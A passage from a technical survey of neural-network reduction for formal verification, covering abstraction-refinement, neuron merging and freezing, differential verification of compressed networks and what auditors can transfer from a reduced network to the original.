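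### Choosing what to merge and what to undo

Any choice of merges within a class is sound, but a poor choice causes many spurious counterexamples. Elboher and colleagues prefer to merge neurons with similar incoming weights. In their example, three neurons have weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) on two inputs. The first and third merge first because they differ by at most 1 in each weight.

Merging all three gives the weights (4, −1). Suppose the verifier then returns the spurious counterexample (1, 0), where the original neurons have values 1, 4 and 2 and the merged neuron has value 4. The refinement rule scores each original neuron by multiplying the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value and taking the largest product. The scores are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the first neuron becomes separate again. The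 rule ignores outgoing weights, so it may first separate a neuron that hardly affects the output.

The engineer also has to decide how far to merge before the first query. They can stop as soon as the abstract network violates the property on some sampled input, since any further merging would certainly lead to a counterexample, or they can merge everything the rules allow. Merging everything was almost always faster on ACAS Xu, although Elboher and colleagues had expected stopping early to work better. They suggest that the very small networks are so quick to check that the extra rounds add little time.

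### Faster on most ACAS Xu queries, but not on all

Elboher and colleagues compared the verifier Marabou on its own with Marabou inside their procedure, allowing 20 hours per query. They checked two safety properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and robustness around 20 inputs per network. For robustness, they checked whether a small change to the input, within a radius of 0.1, could change the network's decision by making the second-best advice overtake the best.

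| | 90 safety queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Mean size of the final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |

The medians cover only queries that both versions solved. Before abstraction, each network had 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs. On the robustness queries, abstraction was usually hundreds of times faster, but it left 95 queries unsolved, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. An engineer with two processors could run both versions at once and stop when either finishes.

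On the safety queries, the final abstract networks were larger on average than the originals. The initial splitting can turn 300 hidden neurons into 1,200, and refinement had restored many of them. The queries still ran much faster, which the team suggests may be because many neurons remained merged. A faster proof is therefore not evidence that the procedure found a smaller network.

### Freezing neurons at their limits

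Liu and colleagues add a second operation, Freeze, which replaces a neuron with a constant. The constant is the neuron's highest possible value if raising the neuron's value raises the output, and its lowest possible value otherwise. The next layer's biases can absorb the constant, so the neuron can be removed.

In the running example, h3 is never above 1. Freezing it gives ReLU(x1 + x2) + 3, which has a maximum of 5. This proves that y ≤ 6 without the refinement that the merged network needed, though both networks have one hidden neuron. However, the rule that Liu and colleagues use to choose between the operations would select the merge here. It estimates the loss of accuracy from the neurons' typical values and the changes in their incoming weights. Both operations score 0.5, and the rule breaks ties in favor of merging. The estimate leaves out outgoing weights, so it doesn't reflect that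 the merge raises the output much further.

Liu and colleagues also show that the order of merging matters. Suppose neuron p feeds only s and neuron q feeds only t, each with a weight of 1. If the engineer merges p and q first and then s and t, the weight between the merged neurons is 1. If she merges s and t first, it is 2, because she takes the maximum for each of p and q before adding. Starting with the earlier layer gives the tighter bound here, and with these two merges it can never give a looser one. Because merges in neighbouring layers depend on each other, they record the dependencies in a graph and undo a step only after undoing every step that relies on it.

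They tested their tool, NARv, on robustness queries for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100. They ran 25 queries per radius for MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. In the mean times below, an unfinished query counts as 36,000 seconds, the time limit.

| Network | Radius | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with NARv | Mean time alone | Mean time with NARv |
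|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 60 s | 100 s |
| MNIST | 0.03 | 22 | 25 | 7,085 s | 972 s |
| MNIST | 0.04 | 15 | 25 | 17,063 s | 2,458 s |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 7 | 20 | 28,465 s | 8,057 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 8,824 s | 1,582 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 4 | 8 | 28,516 s | 12,545 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.004 | 0 | 7 | 36,000 s | 15,201 s |

Abstraction slowed down the easiest queries and helped most with harder ones. With a second verifier, Planet, NARv cut the mean time on MNIST by 54% to 78%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the number of queries solved from 1 to 21 out of 48. These comparisons used verifiers from 2022 or earlier, so they do not show how much time the method would save with a current one.

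On ACAS Xu, NARv was also much faster than the earlier abstraction tool. With a radius of 0.01, it averaged 50 seconds per query, compared with 629 and 1,373 seconds for the two versions of the earlier tool. With a radius of 0.04 and a one-hour limit, it solved 886 of 900 queries, while the earlier versions solved 327 and 233. NARv's final networks averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the originals, an average reduction of at most 30%.

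In the same tests, the earlier tool's final networks had 684 to 887 hidden neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 104.4 that Elboher and colleagues measured for robustness at a radius of 0.1, where the queries should be harder. The difference may partly arise because Elboher and colleagues asked only whether the second-best advice could win, while Liu and colleagues asked whether the advice could change at all. The time limits also differed. The reduction of about two-thirds in the first paper may therefore depend heavily on how the query is posed.

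### Reusing what an earlier round proved

After each refinement, the verifier normally starts over, although the new network is almost the same as the last one. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, reuse some results from earlier runs. Marabou treats a neuron's on and off states as separate cases. If a merged neuron belongs to the class that raises the output, Marabou may prove that the abstract network has no counterexample in which that neuron is on. When a refinement then splits the neuron in two, the verifier can skip every case in which both new neurons are on, because any counterexample for the refined network is also one for the abstract network, whose output is at least as high.

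It could skip more. The merged neuron's pre-activation is at least as large as either new neuron's, so if either new neuron is on, the merged neuron is on too. The earlier result therefore rules out every case in which either is on. In both versions, the result carries over only if the verifier has made matching choices for the other neurons. Every later neuron that raises the output must be on, and every later one that lowers it must be off, which limits how often the shortcut applies.

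The measured gains were modest. In 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, timeouts fell from 125 to 102, and the verifier examined 21.5% fewer cases on average. It was faster than the earlier tool on 188 queries and slower on 119. Recording and checking the earlier results took almost 10% of the running time. The engineer also has to modify the verifier, whereas the basic procedure works with any verifier that returns counterexamples. The 2026 method of Elsaleh and colleagues similarly reuses results when the domain shrinks, a simpler case because the network stays the same.

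### Raising the limit along with the output

In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the property being checked as well as the network. In their example, the input x lies between 20 and 21, and the network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), which lies between 680 and 714. Merging the two neurons gives an abstract network that computes 7·ReLU(10x), which lies between 1,400 and 1,470. Every input is then a spurious counterexample to the claim that the original never exceeds 800. But the abstract output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original output, so the limit for the abstract network can be 800 + 686 = 1,486. Its output never exceeds this, which proves the claim about the original.

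However, an upper bound of 714 on the original output already proves that it is below 800. The same is true in general. Let u be the computed upper bound on the original network's output and l the computed lower bound on the abstract network's output. The raised limit is c + l − u. If the abstract network's output never exceeds this limit, then l ≤ c + l − u, so u ≤ c, which already proves the property. If u is greater than c, the raised limit is below l, so the abstract network's output still exceeds it on every input. Tightening computed in this way therefore can't prove any property that u does not already prove.

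A direct lower bound on the difference between the two networks would avoid this problem. In the example, the difference is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720. In other cases, such a bound could settle queries that separate bounds cannot.

Cohen and colleagues' tool nevertheless finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks, compared with 1,618 for the earlier abstraction tool. They attribute this improvement to the tightened limits, but most of it probably came from the bounds themselves. With interval arithmetic, the loosest of three ways to compute the bounds, their tool finished 397 of the 900 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the earlier tool. With the best of the three, it finished 851. An engineer could probably get much of this benefit by checking whether u ≤ c before building an abstract network.

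The improvement was also uneven. On the deepest MNIST network, which had 15 hidden layers, the new tool finished 529 queries and the old one 595. Among the ACAS Xu queries that both finished, the old tool was faster on 272 and the new one on 115.

### Merging neurons that agree on data

The merging rules so far compare weights or use proved limits on a neuron's value. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) instead runs a set of inputs through the network, records each neuron's output values as a list, and uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar lists. One neuron in each group stays and takes over the outgoing weights of the others. A search finds the smallest number of groups in each layer that keeps accuracy above a chosen level.

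On MNIST networks with six hidden layers, this removed 5.7% of the neurons from layers of 50, 39.9% from layers of 300 and 61.7% from layers of 1,000, while accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points. The verifier DeepPoly timed out after an hour on the widest original network but finished in less than 21 minutes on the reduced one. Ashok and colleagues suggest that an engineer could deploy the reduced network in place of the original. The proof would then apply to the network in use, but not to the original.

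Transferring the proof from the smaller network to the original requires a bound on the error from merging neurons. The bound is calculated layer by layer, by multiplying the previous layer's error by the weights and adding the largest distance between a removed neuron's values and those of its representative. But these distances are measured on the recorded inputs, so the bound covers only those inputs.

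The running example shows how this can go wrong. If x2 is 0 in every recorded input, h1 and h3 always have the same value, so the measured distance between them is 0. Merging h3 into h1 gives 4·ReLU(x1 + x2). Both networks output 4 at (1, 0), consistent with the bound, but at (1, 0.1) the original outputs 3.8 and the merged network outputs 4.4. A robustness proof has to cover every input near a recorded one, so a transferred proof is valid only if the measured distances also hold for all those inputs.

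The paper's formula for the effect of changing the input has a separate fault. It multiplies signed weights, so positive and negative paths can cancel. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), it gives a change of 0, although the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Using the absolute values of the weights would correct this but loosen the bound.

Even with distances measured only on data, the proofs didn't transfer to the original network unless the reduction was small. DeepPoly proved the original network, which had layers of 300 neurons, robust around 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After a reduction of 14.7%, the whole process took 36 minutes, and the proofs for 195 images transferred. At 18.1%, only 63 transferred. At 19.4%, none did, although DeepPoly still proved the reduced network robust around 196 images. The clustering could remove 39.9% of this network's neurons with almost no loss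 of accuracy, so the error bound limited the reduction much more than accuracy did.

### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Chau and colleagues extend this approach by replacing a neuron with a weighted sum of several others, so each remaining neuron can help replace many removed ones. Their tool, LiNNA, keeps the neurons whose values vary most across the recorded inputs, then uses least squares to choose the weights that best reproduce the removed neurons' values.

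Suppose the recorded inputs in the running example are the four corners of the domain, and the tool keeps h1. At (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), h1 is 0, 1, 1 and 2, and h3 is 0, 1, 0 and 0. The best multiple of h1 for replacing h3 is 1/6, so the reduced network is h1 + 3h1/6 = 1.5·ReLU(x1 + x2). It gives 1.5 at (1, 0), where the original gives 4, and 3 at (1, 1), where the original gives 2. So it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, although it is closer to the original on average than 4·ReLU(x1 + x2).

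On MNIST networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, LiNNA removed 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for the LiNNA team's implementation of Prabhakar's approximate merging. On a network with three layers of 100 neurons, LiNNA was also more accurate than DeepAbstract at every level of reduction. Across several MNIST networks, LiNNA's median running times were 2 to 3 seconds, compared with 187 to 2,420 seconds for DeepAbstract.

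These results concern accuracy on test images, as in heuristic pruning, and the team did not test whether the reduced networks speed up a verifier. The team proved an error bound, but it grows geometrically with depth, like Prabhakar's, and they describe it as still not very practical. Like DeepAbstract's bound, it covers only the recorded inputs unless the engineer can prove a limit on the replacement error for other inputs. On unseen data, the actual error never exceeded the error on the recorded inputs and was mostly much smaller.

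LiNNA can also restore neurons when the reduced network gives an input a different label from the original. For the same final size, removing too many neurons and then restoring some gave better accuracy than removing fewer in the first place. After the removals, the tool can detect which replacements cause errors in combination, which would take far too long to predict in advance.

### Replacing neurons with intervals

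Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, start from a stated set of inputs, such as every image within a small radius of a given one. For each neuron, they compute an interval that contains its value for every input in the set, including inputs that were never recorded. They can then remove neurons with narrow intervals by adding each interval, multiplied by the outgoing weight, to the next layer's bias. The bias becomes an interval too, and the reduced network produces a range that is certain to contain the original output.

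Suppose x1 is between 0.9 and 1 and x2 is between 0 and 0.1. Then h1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and h3 between 0.8 and 1. Replacing both neurons with these intervals leaves no hidden neurons and shows that y = h1 + 3h3 lies between 0.9 + 2.4 = 3.3 and 1.1 + 3 = 4.1. The true range is 3.4 to 4. This method resembles Freeze, but it keeps both ends of each interval, so it bounds the output from above and below. It also works for other activation functions, including sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

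Each removed neuron contributes its own interval to the error, so the error depends on the widths of these intervals. Ladner and Althoff describe the method as merging neurons with similar values, but this similarity does not affect the error.

The tool begins with a very small network and keeps more neurons if the proof fails. On MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons and a radius of 0.01, it kept an average of 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified every image in the test. The paper reports that verification time falls to a similar degree. Another experiment used two networks with six layers of 200 neurons and a radius of 0.005, and varied how far a removed neuron's value could lie from one of the activation function's limiting values (0 and 1 for sigmoid, 0 for ReLU). The "verified" columns give the number of images verified as a share of those verified with the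 original network.

| Tolerance | Sigmoid neurons kept | Verified | ReLU neurons kept | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |

A looser tolerance removes many more neurons from the sigmoid network but makes almost no difference for the ReLU network, where nearly all the neurons removed already have outputs within 0.0001 of 0 throughout the region. Most of these are probably stably inactive, so deleting them would not change the network's output there. The large reductions in ReLU networks therefore seem to come mainly from the small input region. When the region's radius falls from 0.005 to 0.001, the share of ReLU neurons kept falls from about 56% to 29%.

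A new image normally needs a new reduced network, but the engineer can reuse an existing network for any smaller region inside the region used to build it. This helps verifiers that divide a hard query into parts, and those that must analyse a drone's neural network controller again at every time step. Once the drone is hovering steadily, its state barely changes, so one reduced network can serve for all later steps as long as the state stays within the region used to build it.

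## Proving how far a compressed network departs from its original

Most of the methods described so far start with a proof about particular neurons and then remove or merge them. An engineer can also compress the network first, using any method, such as deleting small weights, storing weights at lower precision (quantisation) or training a smaller network to imitate the original. She then proves how closely the compressed network matches the original over an input domain. The proof compares only the two finished networks, so it doesn't depend on the compression method.

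### Why separate ranges are loose

Suppose an engineer compresses the reduced running example, y = h1 + 3h3, by changing the weight 3 to 2.5. On any single input, the two outputs differ by 3h3 − 2.5h3 = 0.5h3. For inputs between 0 and 1, this difference is at most 0.5, at (1, 0). Over the same inputs, the original output ranges from 0 to 4 and the compressed output from 0 to 3.5. If she knows only these ranges, she has to allow for a difference of 4, in case the original gives 4 on an input where the compressed network gives 0. More precise ranges would not help, because these are already exact but don't reflect that both networks receive the same input.

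Differential verification avoids this problem by bounding the difference between the networks at every layer. Let v and v′ be the values in the previous layer of the original and compressed networks, W and W′ the weights, and b and b′ the biases. The difference between the next pre-activations is

(Wv + b) − (W′v′ + b′) = (W − W′)v + W′(v − v′) + (b − b′).

The first term is the effect of the weights changed in this layer, and the second carries forward the difference from earlier layers. ReLU never enlarges a difference or reverses its sign. A verifier can therefore start with a difference of 0 at the input and bound the difference layer by layer through to the output. In the example, h1 and h3 are the same in both networks, so the second term is 0 and the first equals 0.5h3.

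Paulsen and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 with a tool called ReluDiff, which uses linear functions of the input as lower and upper bounds on each difference. Where a ReLU makes the difference non-linear, ReluDiff uses numerical intervals instead. Their second tool, NeuroDiff, keeps linear bounds there and is more precise. Both tools require the two networks to have the same layers and neurons.

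### Three calculations side by side

VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, represents values with zonotopes. It writes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of terms that lie between −1 and 1. In the example, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, so the pre-activation of h3 is 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂. VeryDiff approximates the ReLU by the same straight line that Lahav and Katz use, and adds a term for the error:

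h3 = 0.25 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃.

Subtracting one output calculated this way from the other largely cancels the terms for the inputs. The error terms do not cancel, because each network has its own, so the bound on the difference is 1.75, which is better than 4 but still far from 0.5. VeryDiff therefore calculates a third zonotope for the difference itself, alongside the other two. Here it is 0.5 times the expression for h3, which gives the correct maximum of 0.5.

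Each of two matching neurons may be always on, always off or switching, which makes nine combinations. VeryDiff can handle six of them without a new error term for the difference. If the final bound is too loose, VeryDiff halves the range of one input and analyses each half separately. This splitting is not guaranteed to settle every query.

An exact check can always answer the query, given enough time. The engineer gives the MILP encodings of both networks the same input variables and uses a solver to find the largest difference between the networks' outputs. She can also use an SMT solver, which combines a logical search through cases with linear arithmetic, to check whether any difference exceeds ε. But two ACAS Xu networks have 600 hidden neurons between them, and most need a switch variable, so either search can take a long time.

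Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with several other tools on ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, each paired with a pruned version. Some of the pruned versions were also trained further. In each query, the tool had to determine whether the two networks' outputs stay within a given ε of each other.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: refuted | MNIST: proved | MNIST: refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
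| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | – | – |

α,β-CROWN is a general-purpose verifier like Marabou, while NNEquiv and MILPEquiv specialise in equivalence. On the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN and about 7,000 times faster than MILPEquiv, which uses an exact MILP encoding. In a separate comparison with NeuroDiff, VeryDiff proved 169 ACAS Xu queries to NeuroDiff's 121, and 457 MNIST queries to its 410.

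α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples on MNIST, probably because it first searches for them with dedicated attack methods. An engineer who suspects that a compressed network is faulty should therefore run such an attack before trying to prove a bound.

### Agreement where the original is confident

Tracking differences did not help VeryDiff prove that two networks always choose the same class, and it made these proofs slower. The original network's top class may lead by almost nothing, so a bound that allows the lead to shrink by even 0.1 cannot rule out a change of label. Teuber and colleagues argue that this limits every differential method. They also prove that verifying label preservation is coNP-complete, as bounding the error is.

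Requiring agreement only where the original is confident solves this problem, because a confident prediction has a minimum lead. Classifiers usually calculate confidence with the softmax function, which divides e^(zᵢ), for a class with score zᵢ, by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. If class i has a confidence of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ. The ratio of e^(zᵢ) to e^(zⱼ) is then at least δ/(1 − δ), so

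zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

When the original network classifies an input with at least 90% confidence, the lead is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. A compression that never shrinks a lead by as much as 2.2 therefore preserves the label of every such input. The condition on the lead is linear, which makes it easy for a solver to use, but it also admits some less confident inputs. With ten classes and δ = 0.9, some of these have a confidence of only 50%. The proof is still valid, but it has to cover more inputs than the engineer asked for.

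Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive. The input domains were boxes measured in standard deviations of the inputs, rather than small regions around individual examples. VeryDiff proved 77 queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 18 and obtained a guarantee for only ten networks. For three of those ten, VeryDiff did no better, and both tools could guarantee agreement only where the original network's confidence was at least 99.99999%, so the guarantees have little practical use.

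### Networks with no matching neurons

A small network trained to imitate a large one usually has no neurons that correspond to the original's and may have fewer layers. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, compare such networks by merging them into one. The merged network runs both on the same input, carries the shallower network's values forward unchanged while the deeper one computes its extra layers, and subtracts the outputs in a final layer. Xiang and Shao then compute a set that contains every output the merged network can produce. The largest absolute value in this set is a bound ε on the difference between the two networks.

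They call such networks approximately bisimilar with precision ε. Prabhakar uses a similar term, but Prabhakar's bound depends on grouping neurons with similar weights, while the paper's bound needs no correspondence between neurons. The paper mistakenly defines ε as the largest valid value instead of the smallest, but calculates it correctly. A drawback of merging the networks is that errors accumulate if the verifier approximates the two halves separately, much as they do when subtracting two separate zonotopes.

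Xiang and Shao replaced 27 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden neurons, with networks that had two layers of ten neurons. They wanted to check the safety property that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. To allow for the compression error, they enlarged the set of unsafe outputs by ε in every direction. If the small network's outputs stay out of the enlarged set, the original network's outputs stay out of the unsafe set.

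This proved 18 of the original networks safe and left nine undecided. Direct verification showed that six of the nine were safe and three unsafe. Among the 24 safe networks, ε was at most 0.0254 for the 18 proved safe this way and at least 0.0369 for the six left undecided.

Checking the 27 small networks took 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But nine cases remained undecided, and verifying those originals directly takes 1,792 seconds, so the saving is about 19%. Even this may be too high, because computing ε means analysing a merged network that contains the whole original, and Xiang and Shao do not say whether their times include that step. The method makes more sense if the engineer computes ε once and then uses the small network to check many properties.

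### Transferring a classifier's robustness

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar rule for classifiers. An Ising solver is a machine, sometimes optical or quantum, that searches for the best setting of many two-valued variables. Current machines can hold only a limited number of variables, so a pruned network fits on one more easily than the original does.

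Let f be the original and g the small network, and suppose that no score differs by more than τ anywhere in a region. Define a network's margin as the correct class's score minus the highest other score. In going from g to f, the correct class's score can fall by at most τ and the highest other score can rise by at most τ. Therefore

margin of f ≥ margin of g − 2τ.

If a verifier proves that g's margin is above 2τ throughout the region, f's margin is positive there too, so f's prediction is also certified. If g's margin is below −2τ for some input, f misclassifies that input. If g's smallest margin lies between −2τ and 2τ, the engineer has to check f directly or find a smaller τ.

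In the example, suppose the second class has the score 2x2 in both networks. Since τ is 0.5, g's margin has to exceed 1. When x1 is greater than x2, that margin is 3.5(x1 − x2), so the rule certifies the first class only where x1 − x2 is greater than about 0.29, even though f and g give the same label everywhere. The rule allows for changes in both scores that shrink the margin, but only the first class's score differs between the networks. A verifier that bounded the change in the margin directly would need a margin of only 0.5.

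Li and colleagues also give a formula for τ. For each layer, they multiply the size of the weight change by the largest value entering the layer and by the sizes of all later weight matrices, then add the results. In the example this gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, twice the true value, because the largest hidden value belongs to h1, whose weight did not change. In a deep network, the repeated multiplication can make the bound as useless as Prabhakar's. A differential verifier could supply a much smaller τ. None of the paper's experiments test the transfer rule, so its success rate in practice is unknown.

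### Reusing the original's proof

An engineer who only needs the compressed network to have a particular property can prove that property directly, without comparing the two networks' outputs. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) speeds this up by reusing parts of the original network's proof. A proof of this kind does not limit how far the two networks differ.

Suppose we want to prove that the running example never outputs more than 2.4 when x2 is at least 0.8. The verifier checks the two states of h3 separately. If h3 is off, the output is x1 + x2, which is at most 2. If h3 is on, the output is 4x1 − 2x2, which is at most 2.4. Each state alone rules out a violation, whatever the state of h1. Li and Li call such a set of neuron states a minimal unsat core, which is a set that rules out a violation but would no longer do so if any state were dropped.

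After compression, their tool checks whether each core still rules out a violation. If the weight 3 becomes 2.5, both cores still hold, because the maxima are now 2 and 2.3. If rounding instead raised the weight to 3.5, the output could reach 2.5 with h3 on, so that core would fail and the tool would search that case again.

Li and Li tested quantisation on the 45 ACAS Xu networks with two safety properties. To test pruning, they removed 20% of the connections from eight MNIST networks, which ranged from two layers of 10 neurons to two layers of 100 and twelve layers of 15. They then checked robustness within a radius of 0.1 of four images per network.

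| | Quantised ACAS Xu | Pruned MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Cores that survived | At least 90% in every case, and all of them in 17.4% of cases | At least 80% in 47.2% of cases, but at most 20% in 16.7% |
| Average speed-up | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |
| Previously unsolved queries now solved | 34.2% | 19.0% |

Li and Li conclude that proofs carry over better to quantised networks, because quantisation mostly preserves which neurons are on, while pruning can remove connections that a core depends on. This is plausible, but the quantised and pruned cases also used different networks and properties, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the compression method. The pruning percentages are also slightly doubtful, because they fit a total of 36 cases, whereas eight networks and four images make 32.

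The team measured the speed-ups against its own basic solver, which it built to isolate the effect of reusing cores, and it acknowledges that the solver's overall performance may be unsatisfactory. In three of the pruning problems, reuse made verification much slower. On ACAS Xu, reuse mostly did not help when the property was false.

### Accepting a small probability of error

*SimCert*, partly by the same team, does compare the two networks' outputs. It tracks differences layer by layer, as NeuroDiff does, and keeps each pruned neuron in the comparison with its value fixed at 0, so that the layers still have the same width. The difference at a pruned neuron is therefore its original value. VeryDiff can similarly handle layers of different widths by adding rows of zeros.

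The layer-by-layer calculation gives two linear functions of the input, one above the true difference and one below it. Instead of finding their worst values, *SimCert* bounds the probability that a random input from the region takes the difference beyond ε. An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality for such estimates, which depends only on the range of possible values. *SimCert* uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes account of the variance. For a quantity with variance σ² that never strays more than M from its mean, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

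exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

If compression changes the output by nearly the same amount for most inputs, the variance is small and this bound is usually tighter.

The paper illustrates this with a single input x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and a difference that lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the difference stays within 0.5 of zero for at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. Both figures are far below the 77.8% guaranteed by the two lines themselves, since the upper line never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −5/9.

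*SimCert*'s largest test used a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons. It allowed 30 random pixels to vary and measured how far their values could change before the guarantee failed, so the results are radii rather than shares of queries solved.

| Share pruned | Allowed difference | Radius with certainty (NeuroDiff) | Radius at 99.99% (PROVEN) | Radius at 99.99% (*SimCert*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
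| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the allowed difference grows with the amount of pruning. Within each row, giving up certainty extends the radius by only 9% to 20%. This seems a poor trade for a safety-critical system, since the engineer could keep a full guarantee by accepting a slightly smaller region. On MNIST networks with three and four layers of 1,024 neurons, *SimCert*'s radii at 99.99% were 53% and 44% larger than PROVEN's, but the paper does not compare them with radii under a full guarantee.

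The 99.99% probability is also based on the assumption that each pixel varies independently and at random. Real images do not vary like this, and an attacker would choose the pixel values deliberately. The probability therefore does not measure the failure rate in use.

### When to compress first

Some compression methods, such as quantisation and retraining, change weights throughout the network. They leave no list of removed neurons to prove redundant, so the proof has to come after compression. Compressing first is also more promising for networks trained in the ordinary way. LEO and ISA found nothing to remove in MNIST classifiers trained without ℓ1 regularisation, while VeryDiff proved hundreds of error bounds for pruned MNIST networks. Those bounds cover only limited changes to particular images.

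A single comparison of the compressed network with the original also measures the combined effect of all the changes. When Lahav and Katz added up the worst-case errors of individual replacements, their bound on the total error reached 525.1 after removing less than 5% of neurons. Xiang and Shao removed 280 of 300 hidden neurons and proved that the error stayed below 0.19. These figures suggest how much looser a bound can be when each change is bounded separately, although they are not directly comparable because the second covers a narrow set of encounters and the scores may be on different scales.

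Proving neurons redundant one at a time is better than comparing the two finished networks when the outputs must stay exactly the same. It also allows partial success, because if a query about one neuron times out, that neuron stays in the network and the other deletions remain valid. A comparison that times out gives no guarantee. The individual queries can also be much smaller, since a comparison has to include both networks in full.

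Teuber and colleagues warn that differential verification may lose some of its speed advantage as the compressed network's weights move further from the original's, so it suits quantisation and light pruning better than drastic compression.

An engineer can also combine the two approaches by first deleting the neurons she can prove are always off in the domain, then pruning or quantising what remains, and finally bounding the error. The deletions do not change the output within the domain, so she can compare the final network with the exactly reduced network, which is smaller than the original, and the bound still applies to the original.

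## What an auditor can check and carry over

An auditor who receives a reduced network, with a proof of how it relates to the original, can study the reduced network instead. But only some of the findings are also true of the original.

### Findings about inputs and outputs

If two networks are equivalent on a domain, any statement about inputs and outputs there that is true of one is true of the other. For example, if an auditor proves that the reduced network y = h1 + 3h3 never outputs more than 4 on that domain, the same limit holds for the original. The two networks also respond the same way to small changes in the input, at least away from the domain's edge, so explanations based on that response carry over.

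Faults carry over in the same way. Suppose someone has trained a backdoor, a harmful response to a particular trigger, into the network. Exact reduction preserves the backdoor if the trigger is in the domain, so an auditor can find it in either network. If the trigger is outside the domain, the reduction may remove the response, and an auditor who examines only the smaller network will then miss it. Deleting h2 from the running example removed a response of this kind. An auditor who is worried about unusual inputs should insist on a domain that includes them or test the original network.

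Weaker guarantees support weaker conclusions about the original network. The table shows what an auditor can conclude when the reduced network's output stays at or below a limit c, and when it exceeds c for some input.

| Relation between the networks on the domain | Reduced network never exceeds c | Reduced network exceeds c at some input |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | Original never exceeds c | Original exceeds c there too |
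| Outputs within ε of each other | Original never exceeds c + ε | Original exceeds c there if the excess is more than ε |
| Same predicted class | No conclusion | No conclusion |
| Reduced output never below the original's | Original never exceeds c | No conclusion |

If a reduction is label-preserving, any finding about the predicted class in either network also holds for the other, but the reduction doesn't support any conclusion about scores. Where the last column has no firm answer, the auditor can run the input through the original network.

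### Findings about individual neurons

If the engineer deletes only stably inactive neurons, every remaining neuron keeps its value for every input in the domain, because the deleted ones contributed 0. So if an auditor finds that a neuron in the reduced network responds only to a certain kind of input, that finding also holds for the same neuron in the original.

Exact merging usually preserves the remaining neurons' values too, but it changes how much the output depends on each one. After h4 is merged into h3, h3 keeps its value, but its weight in the output rises from 1 to 3. Auditors often test a neuron's importance by setting it to 0. At (1, 0), setting h3 to 0 lowers the reduced network's output from 4 to 1, but lowers the original's only to 3, because h4 still contributes. An auditor who tested only the reduced network would therefore overestimate h3's importance in the original.

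Other reductions leave some neurons with no counterpart to compare. Folding removes a whole layer, and replacing a group of always-on neurons with K + 1 new ones introduces sums that no neuron in the original computes. Removing a neuron that switches can also change values in later layers even if the output stays the same. In the earlier example r = ReLU(g − 5h3), deleting h3 never changes r, but it raises r's pre-activation from −5 to 0 at (1, 0). A label-preserving removal may change even the output scores. To draw conclusions about the original's internal workings, an auditor therefore needs a record of every reduction and of which original neuron each remaining one corresponds to.

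### When someone changes the weights

The proofs apply to fixed weights. If someone trains the original network further (fine-tuning), a neuron that was always off can become active.

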